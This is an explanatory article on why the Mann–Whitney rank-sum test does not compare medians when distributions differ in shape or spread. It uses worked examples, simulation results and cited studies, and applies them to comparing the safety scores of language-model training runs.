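# Why the Mann–Whitney test is not a test of medians, and how to compare safety-training runs whose scores differ in spread and shape

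## What does the Mann–Whitney test measure when two training runs are compared?

The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks whether the values in one group tend to be larger than the values in another. It uses ranks, the positions of the values in one sorted list, so it doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. Researchers in many fields use it where they distrust the t-test, which compares two means. The Mann–Whitney test compares two medians only if the two distributions have the same shape and spread, but textbooks and reviews, including *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, often describe it as a comparison of medians.

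The condition matters for AI safety because developers compare model versions by scoring their responses, and safety training can change the shape of the score distribution as well as its level.

### From a training run to a score distribution

Safety training adjusts a language model so that it declines harmful requests and handles sensitive ones with care. A training run carries out the training procedure once and produces one model. Each run has its own random seed, a number that determines the order of the data and other chance elements. A model variant is a model produced by one version of the procedure. The usual question is whether variant B, from a new version, is safer than variant A, from the old one.

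Evaluators give both variants the same prompts, collect the responses and have another model grade them. The responses depend partly on chance. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, the models answer at temperature 1.0, which means they pick each word at random according to their own probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next.

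The grader is usually a reward model or a judge. A reward model is a network that outputs a single number for a response, often on a scale without fixed ends. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model to build a safety score, which fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0 during further training of Qwen3-8B on ordinary, harmless instructions. A judge is a general-purpose language model that grades responses by written instructions. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a judge gives every response a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, and its safe-or-unsafe labels agreed with those of clinicians in 88.8% of a sample. *DataShield* (2026) also uses a 1-to-5 harm scale. On both scales, a lower score means a safer response. Subtracting each score from 6 reverses this, so in what follows a higher score always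 means a safer response.

Papers then summarize the scores as either an average or the share that passes a threshold, and the thresholds vary. A harm score of 3 counts as unsafe in the medical study, while *DataShield* counts only 4 and 5. Both summaries discard the score distribution, which is how often a variant's responses receive each score over the fixed set of prompts.

The mean of a distribution is its average. A quantile is the score below which a given share of the distribution lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. Spread is how far scores typically lie from the centre, usually measured by the standard deviation. A skewed distribution is lopsided, as when most responses score near the top and a thin tail extends towards the bottom. Rare extreme scores pull the mean towards the tail but hardly move the median.

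Suppose variant A gives 100 responses, of which 90 score 5 and 10 score 1. Variant B also gives 100, of which 60 score 5 and 40 score 4. Both have a mean of 4.6 and a median of 5. The standard deviation is 1.2 for A and about 0.5 for B, and the 5% quantile is 1 for A and 4 for B. Comparing only means and medians would miss these differences, which matter to anyone worried about the worst responses.

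### The test, step by step

Let n be the number of scores from A, m the number from B, and N = n + m. A small example with n = m = 4 is enough to show the whole procedure. A's scores are 2, 4, 5 and 9, and B's are 1, 3, 6 and 7. First pool the eight scores, sort them and number them from the bottom:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | B | A | B | A | A | B | B | A |
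| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The next step is to add up the ranks of one variant. B's ranks are 1, 3, 6 and 7 (which happen to equal its scores), and they sum to 17. The test statistic U is this rank sum minus m(m+1)/2, the smallest value the sum could have taken. Here that minimum is 10, so U = 7.

U is the number of pairs, one score from each variant, in which B's score is higher. Oku (2026) shows this in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation* by comparing each B score's rank in the pooled list with its rank among the B scores alone. The difference is the number of A scores below it. For B's four scores the differences are 0, 1, 3 and 3, which again gives U = 7. There are nm = 16 pairs, so B's score is higher in 7/16 of them, or 0.4375.

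That fraction estimates a property of the two distributions called stochastic superiority, θ, the probability that a random score from B exceeds a random score from A, with ties counted as half:

θ = P(A < B) + ½ P(A = B)

The estimate is right on average whatever the two distributions look like. Each of the nm pairs adds 1, ½ or 0 to U, and the expected contribution is θ, so the expected value of U is nmθ. In machine learning, the same quantity is called the AUC, the area under the curve that plots a classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate.

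The last step is to ask whether U is further from the middle than chance would put it. This takes a null hypothesis, a statement about the distributions that the data may lead one to reject, and the test's calculations start from the statement that the two distributions are identical. Emerson (2011), in *Some Observations on the Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test*, derives the consequences. If the distributions are identical, B's ranks behave like m numbers drawn without replacement from 1 to N. Each has an average of (N+1)/2, so the rank sum averages m(N+1)/2, and subtracting m(m+1)/2 leaves a mean for U of nm/2. For the variance, a single rank has variance (N²−1)/12, and any two ranks have covariance −(N+1)/12, since drawing a high number leaves lower ones for the rest. Adding m variances and m(m−1) covariances gives

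Var(U) = m(N²−1)/12 − m(m−1)(N+1)/12 = nm(N+1)/12

In the example, the mean is 8 and the variance is 12, so the standard deviation is about 3.5. The observed 7 is less than a third of a standard deviation below the mean. With samples this small, we can count the possible outcomes. There are 70 ways to assign four of the eight ranks to B, and 62 of them put U at least as far from 8 as 7 is. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, is therefore 62/70, or 0.89, which gives no reason to reject the null hypothesis. For larger samples, we use a normal curve with the same mean and variance instead of counting.

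A test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below the nominal level, usually 5%. The type I error rate is how often a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. When the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, the Mann–Whitney test's type I error rate matches the nominal level, apart from rounding in small samples.

Judge scores on a five-point scale produce hundreds of ties. Tied scores share the average of the ranks they occupy, which is why each tie counts as half a point in θ. Ties also multiply the variance of the test statistic by roughly 1 − Σp³, where each p is the share of all pooled scores at one value. If 80% of responses score 5 and 20% score 4, the factor is 0.48, and the formula for untied data would give more than twice the correct variance. Standard software makes this correction.

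### What θ leaves out

U counts wins regardless of their size. In the earlier example of two 100-response variants, a random B response beats a random A response in 10% of pairs, ties with it in 54% and loses in 36%. This gives a θ of 0.37, which favours A even though ten of A's responses are at the very bottom of the scale, because B's narrow losses (a 4 against a 5) outnumber its large wins (a 4 or a 5 against a 1).

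The pairs also ignore the prompts. A response from B about drug doses meets a response from A about explosives as often as it meets A's answer to the same question. (The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a different procedure with a confusingly similar name, is the one for matched pairs.)

θ describes a pair of variants, not a single variant. Oku gives three groups of scores, x = (1, 6, 8), y = (2, 4, 9) and z = (3, 5, 7). The y score is higher than the x score in five of nine pairs, z is higher than y in five of nine, and x is higher than z in five of nine. Ranking three variants by θ can therefore form a cycle, which cannot happen with means, medians or any other number computed from each variant separately.

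### What Wilcoxon, Mann and Whitney set out to test

Frank Wilcoxon was an industrial chemist with many small experiments to analyse. According to Noether (1992), in *Introduction to Wilcoxon (1945) Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, he mainly wanted something quicker to compute than many t-statistics. The magazine *Significance* reprints the data from his 1945 paper, the percentage of flies that two sprays killed in eight trials each. The rank sums were 91 and 45, and Wilcoxon put the probability of a total as low as 45 at between roughly 1% and 2%. He took this as a sign that one spray's whole distribution lay lower than the other's. According to Berry, Mielke and Johnston (2012), in *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test*, his method covered only samples of equal size.

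Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...*, extended the method to samples of unequal size, computed exact tables up to n = m = 8 and proved that U approaches a normal distribution. (Their U counts the pairs in the opposite direction, which makes no substantive difference.) Their null hypothesis was that the two distributions are identical. Their alternative was that one distribution function lies above the other at every point, so that one variable is larger across the whole range and not just at the median.

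### Three null hypotheses

Readers of a Mann–Whitney result may have any of three null hypotheses in mind: that the two distributions are identical, that θ = 1/2, or that the two medians are equal. Emerson calls the first a "strong" null and a statement about one summary quantity a "weak" null. Identical distributions have equal medians and θ = 1/2, but two distributions can meet both conditions without being identical.

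Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, gives an example of two clearly different normal distributions, both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. By symmetry, θ is still exactly 1/2, and in 10,000 simulated comparisons with 1,000 values per group, the estimates of θ averaged 0.50001. If the scores of two model variants differed only in spread like this, no amount of data would make the test near certain to reject.

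A test is valid for a null hypothesis if its type I error rate stays at or below the nominal level whenever that hypothesis is true. It is consistent against an alternative if the probability of rejection approaches 1 as the samples grow. The Mann–Whitney test is valid for the null hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. Grendár cites a 1951 proof by David van Dantzig that the test is consistent when θ differs from 1/2 and, at small enough nominal levels, only then. He concludes that the test's actual null hypothesis has always been θ = 1/2.

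Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, argue that the same p-value can belong to several pairs of null and alternative hypotheses, each with its own interpretation. Healy (2026), in *Intro to Hypothesis Testing and Fay & Proschan's (2010) "Perspectives"*, draws on their work to set out a pair in which the null is identical distributions and the alternative is that θ differs from 1/2. The test is valid and consistent for that pair. This seems the better description of the test as software runs it, because the variance nm(N+1)/12 assumes identical distributions. Grendár has to derive a different variance to test θ = 1/2 in general. Oku illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which the distributions differ. If A's scores lie between −1 and 1 and B's between −100 and 100, A's ranks bunch in the middle of the pooled list instead of spreading out like a random draw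 from 1 to N.

A rejection is therefore evidence that the two distributions differ, and U/nm estimates which run is more likely to have the higher score when one score is drawn at random from each. Concluding that the medians differ requires a further assumption.

### The location-shift assumption

The assumption, called a location shift, is that B's distribution is A's distribution moved along the scale by some amount Δ, with shape and spread unchanged. Emerson notes that the means and every quantile, including the median, then differ by Δ. The medians are therefore equal if and only if Δ = 0, which makes the two distributions identical.

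A random score from B can be written as A′ + Δ, where A′ is a fresh draw from A's distribution. It is higher than a random score A from the other run when A − A′ is less than Δ. The difference between two independent draws from one distribution is symmetric around zero, so θ is 1/2 if Δ is zero. For continuous scores, θ is above 1/2 if Δ is positive and below 1/2 if Δ is negative. When both distributions are normal, a shift of one standard deviation gives a θ of about 0.76. All three null hypotheses are equivalent to Δ = 0, so a test of any one is a test of the others.

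If two runs' score distributions differ only by a shift, the Mann–Whitney test is just as much a test of means as of medians, because a shift moves both by the same amount. The statistician Michael J. Campbell makes this point in a remark that the software company GraphPad quotes in *The Mann-Whitney test doesn't really compare medians*. A shift also moves the 5% quantile by that amount, so an author who assumes a shift to report that the medians differed could equally well report that the means differed, or that the worst responses did.

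*t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* gives equal medians as the null hypothesis only for distributions that differ in location alone. It adds that a difference in means or medians usually comes with a difference in spread. Scores on a judge's five-point scale can almost never differ in location alone. Shifting a variant's scores upward would turn any 5s into 6s, so two variants that both earn some 5s cannot differ by a location shift. Reward-model scores without a ceiling can, but only if training raises every quantile by the same amount.

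## Why can the test reject when the two medians are equal?

Two score distributions that are not shifted copies of each other can share a median and still have a θ well away from 1/2. The Mann–Whitney test then rejects more often as the samples grow. Two distributions can also share a median, have θ = 1/2 and differ only in spread. The test then uses the wrong variance and rejects too often or too rarely.

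### Splitting the pairs at the median

Suppose that scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, and that variants A and B have the same median score. Draw one score from each variant at random. Each score falls below the common median with probability 1/2 and above it with probability 1/2, and the two draws are independent. There are therefore four equally likely cases:

| | B's score is below the median | B's score is above the median |
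|---|---|---|
| A's score is below the median | B is higher with probability a | B is always higher |
| A's score is above the median | B is never higher | B is higher with probability b |

When the two scores fall on opposite sides of the median, the median alone determines which is higher. When they fall on the same side, it gives no help. Here a is the chance that B's score is the higher one when both lie below the median, and b is the same chance when both lie above it. Each case has weight 1/4, so

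θ = ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 0 + ¼ · a + ¼ · b = 1/4 + (a + b)/4

Both a and b can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so equal medians allow any θ from 1/4 to 3/4. For θ to equal 1/2, a and b must add up to 1. They do if the two distributions are identical, since a and b are then both 1/2, but equal medians alone don't guarantee that sum.

An example from Oku comes close to the upper limit. Both distributions run from 0 to 2 and have a median of 1. A's scores cluster towards the bottom of each half (0 to 1 and 1 to 2), while B's cluster towards the top. Within each half, A follows a beta(2, 5) distribution and B a beta(5, 2). When both scores fall in the same half, B's is higher with probability 0.96, so θ is 1/4 + 1.92/4 = 0.73, about the same as for two normal distributions whose medians differ by 0.87 standard deviations.

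### Example 1: a longer lower tail

Oku's shapes are unusual, but a single long tail is enough to make the test reject when the medians are equal. Let A's scores be uniform on (−1, 1), meaning all values in that interval are equally likely. The upper half of B's scores is uniform on (0, 1), as in A, but the lower half is uniform on (−5, 0). Both medians are 0.

The upper halves are identical, so b = 1/2. Below the median, a B score has a chance of beating an A score only if it is above −1. One in five of B's lower scores is, and those beat A's lower scores half the time, so a = 1/10. Therefore

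θ = 1/4 + (0.1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.40

At a nominal level of 5%, a normal approximation gives rejection rates of about 41% with 50 scores from each variant, 68% with 100, 93% with 200 and 99.8% with 400. An evaluator who took such a rejection to mean that the median score had fallen would almost certainly repeat the mistake with a larger sample. The rejection does reflect a real difference, because B is worse in its lower half, but the medians are equal.

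A change in the upper half has the same effect. Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, compares a uniform distribution on (0, 1) with one that has half its values spread evenly over (0, 0.5) and half over (0.5, 1.5). Both medians are 0.5. The lower halves match, so a = 1/2, and the stretched upper half makes b = 3/4. Although θ is only 0.5625, the rejection rate in Karch's simulations climbed towards 100% as the samples grew.

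### Ties at the median

Judge scores come in whole numbers, and many of them may equal the median. The four-case split then needs extra cases for scores exactly at the median, and θ can be even further from 1/2. Suppose that just over half of A's scores equal the median and the rest lie below it, while just over half of B's equal the same median and the rest lie above it. A and B then tie in about a quarter of pairs, and B scores higher in the rest. With each tie counted as half, θ is close to 7/8.

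UCLA's statistical consultants gave this example to a client who had obtained a significant Mann–Whitney result from two groups with equal medians. Each group has 60 observations. The first has 20 each of −2, 0 and 5, and the second has 20 each of −1, 0 and 10, so both medians are 0. There are nine ways to pair a value from the first group with one from the second, and the second group's value is higher in five, equal in one and lower in three. Counting the tie as half, the estimate of θ is 5.5/9, or 0.61. The Mann–Whitney test gives rank sums of 3,230 and 4,030 and a p-value of 0.031, while a test of the medians gives a p-value of 1.

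UCLA describes such cases as possible but not very common, but they are easy to produce on a five-point safety scale. Suppose A scores 5 on 60 of 100 responses and 4 on the other 40, while B scores 5 on 90 and 4 on 10. Both medians are 5, θ is 0.65 and the Mann–Whitney p-value is about one in a million. Most readers would agree that B did better, and the test is right to reject. The median does not reflect the improvement because it stays at 5 as long as more than half the responses score 5.

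### The median of the differences

The test does have a connection to a median, which may help explain the confusion. In *On the consistency and the power of Wilcoxon's two sample test*, which contains the consistency proof mentioned earlier, van Dantzig (1951) observes that θ differs from 1/2 exactly when the difference between a random score from one group and a random score from the other has a median other than zero. With one reservation about significance levels, he concludes that the procedure can be used to test the median of that difference.

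The mean of B − A always equals the mean of B minus the mean of A, but the median of B − A can differ from the median of B minus the median of A. In Example 1, the median of B − A is about −0.38 even though A and B have equal medians.

To find that figure, move B's whole distribution up by an amount d until θ reaches 1/2. For d between 0 and 1, averaging over B's shifted scores gives

θ = ½ [(1 + d) − (1 + d)²/5]

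At d = 0 this is 0.40, as before. Setting it equal to 1/2 gives (1 + d)² − 5(1 + d) + 5 = 0, and the relevant solution is d = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

The shift also provides the converse of Example 1. B's median is now 0.382 and A's is still 0, a difference of nearly a fifth of A's whole range, but θ is exactly 1/2. With large samples of equal size, the test rejects about 7% of the time, hardly more often than if the two variants were identical. Collecting more scores doesn't raise the 7% rate.

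If B moves up by only 0.2, its median is 0.2 higher than A's, but θ is 0.456, which favours A. With 2,000 scores from each variant, the test rejects in more than 99% of repetitions and the rank sums favour A, so anyone who reads the result as a comparison of medians gets the direction wrong.

Oku plots two distributions with more familiar shapes that show the same conflict, chosen to make θ very close to 1/2. One is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The other is a mixture that draws 70% of its values from a normal distribution with mean −1 and 30% from one with mean 2.9, both with variance 1. A comparison of medians favours the first (0 against about −0.43), but a comparison of means favours the second (0.17 against 0).

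### Example 2: a wider spread in both directions

A is still uniform on (−1, 1), and B is now uniform on (−5, 5). B's lower half, including its very poor scores, is the same as in Example 1, but its upper half now extends equally far above 0. So a is still 1/10 and b rises to 9/10. Since a + b = 1, θ = 1/2.

The 5% quantile is −0.9 for A and −4.5 for B, and 40% of B's scores are lower than any score A can produce. In Example 1, the test rejected 93% of the time with 200 scores from each variant. Here, with the same lower half and the same sample sizes, it rejects about 8.8% of the time, because B's very good scores cancel its very bad ones in the count of pairs. Half of those rejections are in B's favour.

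Hart (2001), in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, warned clinical researchers that the test can detect differences in shape and spread as well as in medians. This holds for Example 1, where the extra spread is all on one side, but hardly for Example 2.

The 8.8% is also above the nominal 5%, even though the medians are equal and θ = 1/2. The excess comes from the variance of U. U is the sum of nm pair results, each with variance θ(1 − θ). Two pair results are independent unless the pairs share a score. For instance, a very low A score is probably below both of the B scores it is compared with.

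Let F(x) be the share of A's distribution at or below x, and G(x) the same share for B. The covariance between two pairs that share an A score is the variance of G(A), the value of G at a random A score. For two pairs that share a B score, it is the variance of F(B). Each pair shares its A score with m − 1 others and its B score with n − 1 others. Adding everything up gives the formula in van Dantzig's paper:

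Var(U) = nm [(m − 1) Var G(A) + (n − 1) Var F(B) + θ(1 − θ)]

If the two distributions are identical, G(A) and F(B) are both uniform on (0, 1), so each has variance 1/12, and θ(1 − θ) is 1/4. The bracket becomes (N + 1)/12, which gives the null variance the test uses.

In Example 2, neither G(A) nor F(B) is uniform on (0, 1). All of A's scores fall in the middle fifth of B's range, so G(A) lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and has a variance of 0.0033. F(B) is 0 for the 40% of B's scores that lie below A's range and 1 for the 40% above it. For the remaining 20%, it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its mean square is 0.4 + 0.2/3 = 0.467, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.25, leaves a variance of 0.217. If the two distributions were identical, both variances would be 0.083.

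Since the formula multiplies the large variance by n − 1 and the small one by m − 1, the size of the error depends on which variant supplies more scores:

| Scores from A (narrow) | Scores from B (wide) | True variance ÷ null variance | Rejection rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1.32 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 25 | 2.07 | 17% |
| 25 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.8% |

The last column follows from the rule that the test rejects when U is more than 1.96 null standard deviations from nm/2. If the true variance of U is 2.07 times the null variance, that distance is 1.96/√2.07 = 1.36 true standard deviations, and a normal variable lies further than that from its mean 17% of the time.

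This pattern arises because most B scores exceed either all of A's scores or none of them, so U depends mainly on the share of B scores that happen to be high. With 25 B scores, that share varies a good deal from sample to sample, and having 100 A scores doesn't reduce the variation. With 100 B scores, it is much more stable. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* likewise finds that when variances differ, the test is too liberal or too conservative depending on which group varies more and how the sample sizes compare.

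### One fault grows with the sample and the other has a ceiling

The two examples show different faults. In Example 1, the medians are equal but θ, which the test estimates, isn't 1/2. In Example 2, θ is 1/2 and only the variance the test assumes is wrong. Van Dantzig's proof shows why more data makes the first fault worse and leaves the second roughly unchanged.

He first bounds the variance of U. G(A) lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1 − θ, so its variance can't exceed θ(1 − θ), and the same limit holds for F(B). The true variance of U is therefore at most three times the null variance for any two continuous distributions.

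Next comes the distance between the expected value of U and nm/2, the value that the test treats as normal. Measured in null standard deviations, this distance is

|θ − ½| · √(12nm/(N + 1))

If θ differs from 1/2, the distance between the expected value of U and its expected value under the null hypothesis, measured in null standard deviations, grows without limit as both samples grow, roughly in proportion to the square root of the sample size. The standard deviation of U stays below √3 null standard deviations. With large enough samples, U therefore almost always falls beyond the rejection threshold, and the rejection rate tends to 100%, even if θ is only 0.51.

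If θ equals 1/2, the distance is zero at every sample size, and only the spread can be wrong. Van Dantzig used an inequality that holds for any distribution with a given variance. For a two-sided test at 5%, it limits the rejection rate to at most 3/1.96², or 78%, which shows that the test is not consistent in this case. He called the estimate rough, and added in a note that Erich Lehmann had just proved U to be approximately normal in large samples even when the two distributions differ. If U is normal and its variance is three times the null variance, the test rejects about 26% of the time. The rejection rate comes near that limit only when one sample is vastly larger than the other. With equal sample sizes, the variance is at most 1.5 times the null variance, and the rejection rate is at most about 11%.

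Grendár (2026), in *Detection coherence of tests*, gets the same 11% in a different way. He also takes two normal distributions centred at 0, but with variances of 1 and 100. With equal sample sizes, the rejection rate settles at about 9.5% as the samples grow, and this limit rises to 11.0% as the ratio of the variances grows without bound. When he instead compares two normal distributions with equal variances and means half a unit apart, the rejection rate reaches practically 100% at a sample size of about 200.

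Grendár calls the set of pairs with θ = 1/2 but different distributions the test's blind spot. He calls a failure to reject such a pair a missed discovery, and a rejection a spurious discovery, because the two distributions do not differ in what the test measures. Collecting more data does not change how often either happens. An earlier author, van der Vaart, counted these rejections as type I errors, but Grendár counts them as power, because the null hypothesis that the distributions are identical is false. The disagreement disappears once the null hypothesis is stated. For someone who wants to know whether two medians differ, or whether θ differs from 1/2, the rejections in Example 2 are false rejections.

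The ceiling of 11% assumes continuous scores, and ties can push the rate above it. Grendár takes an example from the statistician Zaremba, who simplified one that Gnedenko gave in 1958. On a judge's scale, every response from A would score 3, while B's responses would score 1 or 5 with equal probability, so θ is 1/2. The usual correction for ties reduces the null variance, but with samples of equal size the true variance is 16/9 of the corrected figure, and the rejection rate is about 14%. If B's sample is far larger than A's, the rate falls towards zero instead. Gnedenko concluded from this second case that we should doubt any claim that two distributions coincide when it rests on this test.

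Karch gives a less extreme case on a four-point scale. In a hypothetical trial of a therapy for depression with 10,000 people in each group, 20% of the control group do not improve, 30% improve slightly, 30% improve substantially and 20% are free of symptoms. The figures for the treated group are 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. The count of pairs is exactly even, at 50 million out of 100 million, and the p-value is above 0.999. Yet the share of people with no improvement differs by more than nine standard errors. If the categories were safety grades, the second variant would have a quarter fewer responses in the worst grade, and the Mann–Whitney test would not detect this difference.

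### When only the variance is wrong

The first fault cannot occur when A's and B's distributions are both symmetric. B − A is then symmetric around the difference between the two medians, so the median of the differences equals the difference of the medians, and equal medians imply θ = 1/2. Even if the two variants have very different spreads, as in Example 2, the false-rejection rate for equal medians stays below the ceilings above.

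The symmetry need not hold on the original scale. Taking the logarithm of every score, or applying any other increasing function, does not change the ranks. It also transforms the medians in the same way as the scores, so equal medians stay equal.

Lognormal data, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, are strongly skewed. If two lognormal distributions have different medians but the same standard deviation on the log scale, they differ on that scale only by a shift, and the Mann–Whitney test compares their medians correctly. *Analyzing lognormal data* is therefore stricter than it needs to be when it advises against reading the test as a comparison of medians because the two original distributions have different shapes. The article also warns that the test can give small p-values for lognormal distributions with equal medians and different spreads. This warning is sound, but those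 p-values come from the variance alone, since θ is exactly 1/2, and larger samples don't make the problem worse.

A suitable transformation might make reward-model scores with a long lower tail symmetric, but the same transformation would have to work for both variants. No transformation does this in Example 1, because the two upper halves are identical and the two lower halves would have to become identical as well, which they can't because they differ. Nor can any transformation make judge scores symmetric when more than half the responses score 5. A symmetric distribution with more than half its scores at one value must be centred there, with as many scores above that value as below it, and no score is above 5.

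## How large is the error when the test is used to compare medians?

The error can be negligible, or it can make a false rejection almost certain. It grows with the difference in spread, with the skewness of the distributions and, in most cases, with the number of scores.

### Simulations with equal medians

Morten Fagerland and Leiv Sandvik (2009), in *The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test under scrutiny*, measured the error by simulation. They drew samples from normal distributions and from gamma distributions, which are skewed, with one long tail. The larger standard deviation was between 1 and 2 times the smaller. They used five pairs of sample sizes, repeated each comparison 100,000 times and treated equal means and equal medians as separate null hypotheses.

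A small difference in spread can cause a large error. In one case, two groups of 1,000 observations each had equal medians and a skewness of 3, but their standard deviations differed by 10%. (Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and is 0 for a normal distribution.) The test rejected 40% of the time at a nominal level of 5%.

This figure follows from the value of θ. A random value from the wider gamma distribution is higher than one from the other in 47.8% of pairs. With 1,000 values in each sample, the expected value of U is therefore about 1.7 null standard deviations from nm/2. A normal variable centred there falls beyond the 1.96 threshold 40% of the time.

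The long tail here runs towards high values. If it ran towards low values instead, the score from the wider distribution would be higher in 52.2% of pairs. Nearly all the false rejections would then favour the variant with the greater spread, although its worst responses are worse and its median is no better.

Fagerland and Sandvik also found rates far below 5%. As before, these arise when the larger sample comes from the wider distribution. For two normal distributions, one with twice the standard deviation of the other, the variance formula in the previous section gives these rates:

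| Scores from the narrower distribution | Scores from the wider distribution | False rejections of equal medians |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5.9% |
| 100 | 25 | 10.8% |
| 25 | 100 | 1.6% |

A test that rejects only 1.6% of the time when the medians are equal will also miss some real differences that a test with the correct variance would detect.

### Equal means are a different null hypothesis

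The error is often much larger when researchers use the test to compare means. Fagerland and Sandvik explain their results by treating the Mann–Whitney test as a t-test on the ranks, and two groups with equal means can have different mean ranks. For example, a group of 2, 3 and 10 and a group of 4, 5 and 6 both have a mean of 5. The first group's ranks are 1, 2 and 6, with a mean of 3, and the second group's are 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 4. The mean ranks differ because the 10 ranks only one place above the 6.

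Exponential distributions, which are gamma distributions with a skewness of 2, allow an exact comparison of the two null hypotheses. Let A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and start at 0. B has the same shape with standard deviation r, greater than 1, and we move it down by a distance c until either the medians or the means agree. A B score falls below 0 with probability 1 − e^(−c/r), and it then loses to every A score. If it is above 0, it wins with probability r/(1 + r). Therefore

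θ = e^(−c/r) · r/(1 + r)

The medians are equal if c = (r − 1) ln 2, and the means are equal if c = r − 1. With 1,000 scores from each variant, the results are:

| Ratio of standard deviations | θ, medians equal | Rejection rate (calculated) | θ, means equal | Rejection rate (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.492 | 10% | 0.478 | 39% |
| 1.25 | 0.484 | 25% | 0.455 | 94% |
| 1.50 | 0.476 | 45% | 0.430 | 100% |

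The simulated rates come from Fagerland's 2012 article *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*. The article describes both the means and the medians as equal in every comparison. They can't both be equal when two distributions have the same skewed shape but different spreads, because the gap between mean and median is larger in the wider distribution. The rates in the article agree with the calculation for equal means.

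The article reports a rejection rate of 99% for gamma distributions with a skewness of 3 and standard deviations that differ by 10%, which is the error rate when the test is used to compare means. The 2009 study found an error rate of 40% for comparing medians in the same setting.

The size of the error also depends on the family of distributions. For lognormal distributions with the same skewness and the same 10% difference in spread, the article reports a rate of 28%. Matching the medians instead of the means reduces this to about 7%. An evaluator therefore can't determine the size of the error from the skewness and the standard deviations alone.

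### Why larger samples make it worse

Researchers usually expect a large sample to protect them from a doubtful assumption. It does protect the t-test, since the mean of many observations is approximately normal even if the observations are not. For the Mann–Whitney test, a larger sample makes a θ slightly different from 1/2 easier to detect, whether or not the medians differ. The gamma distributions from the 2009 study, with a skewness of 3 and a 10% difference in spread, give these approximate rates when the medians are equal:

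| Scores from each variant | False rejections of equal medians |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8% |
| 250 | 14% |
| 500 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 67% |
| 4,000 | 92% |

The 2012 article found the same pattern when the means were equal. It averaged the Mann–Whitney test's rejection rates over 32 combinations of skewness and spread. As group size increased from 10 to 1,000 observations, the average rose from 9.5% to 75% for gamma distributions and from 5.2% to 54% for lognormal distributions. The rate for a t-test that allows for unequal variances stayed between 4% and 5% throughout.

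Medical research moved in the wrong direction on this point. According to figures Fagerland collected, the median sample sizes in the *Lancet* and the *BMJ* rose from 33 and 37 in September 1972 to more than 3,100 in both journals in September 2007. Over roughly the same period, the share of *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that used t-tests fell from 44% to 26%, while the share that used non-parametric tests, which include the Mann–Whitney test, rose from 11% to 27%. Some of those articles may have analysed ordered categories, for which a rank test is a reasonable choice. But the journal also instructed authors to use non-parametric methods whenever the data were not normal, without mentioning sample size.

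Fagerland suggests another explanation, that researchers may choose whichever test gives the smaller p-value. In his simulations with 1,000 observations per group, the Mann–Whitney test gave the smaller p-value about 90% of the time for gamma distributions and 83% for lognormal ones.

With more unusual distributions, the error rate is high even with small samples. Schlag (2015), in *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing?*, compares a uniform distribution on (0, 1) with one that has just over half its values packed around 0.5 and the rest spread between 1 and 2. Both medians are 0.5, but θ is about 0.75, the highest value possible for continuous scores with equal medians. By a normal approximation, the test rejects about 47% of the time with 10 values per group and 80% with 20. Schlag also cites two earlier simulation studies, in which the highest rejection rates were 12% and 23%.

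### How published research has misread the test

Hart searched the *BMJ* from September 1999 to August 2000 for uses of the Mann–Whitney test. She picked out five papers whose summary figures suggested that the groups differed by more than a shift. Since she chose them for that reason, they don't show how common the problem is. She objects that the papers' statements about medians left out differences that mattered more, but she doesn't argue that the medians were equal.

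The clearest case is *An open prospective randomised trial to reduce the pain of blood glucose testing* (Carley, Libetta and colleagues, 2000), which randomly assigned 60 emergency patients to a skin prick on the earlobe or the thumb. Patients marked their pain on a 100 mm scale. The median was 2 mm for the ear and 8.5 mm for the thumb, with a Mann–Whitney p-value of 0.01.

A difference of 6.5 mm on a 100 mm scale is small, and the paper describes it that way. The difference in spread is larger, with at least three of the 30 thumb patients reporting pain at least twice as high as the highest score in the ear group. Hart points out that patients are likely to care more about the worst pain they might feel than about the median. Carley and colleagues had noticed the difference at the top of the scale, since the sentence Hart quotes goes on to say that no patient in the ear group had high levels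 of pain, but they put the two medians beside the p-value.

Another of the five papers reported that women with breast cancer in affluent areas waited one day less for a first clinic appointment than women in deprived areas. The medians were 6 and 7 days. The lower quartiles, which a quarter of patients fall below, were 1 and 4 days, and the upper quartiles were 13 and 20. A shift would have produced the same gap at all three points, but the gaps were three days at the lower quartile, one day at the median and seven days at the upper quartile, so the reported difference was the smallest of the three.

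In a study of home care for dying patients, median survival was 16 days for those admitted to the service and 8 days for those not admitted. The upper quartiles were 42.5 and 18 days. Hart suggests that admitted patients may have lived about twice as long, rather than eight days longer. If so, the distributions differ by a shift on a logarithmic scale, and the Mann–Whitney test does compare their medians. The error would be to read the difference as eight days for everyone.

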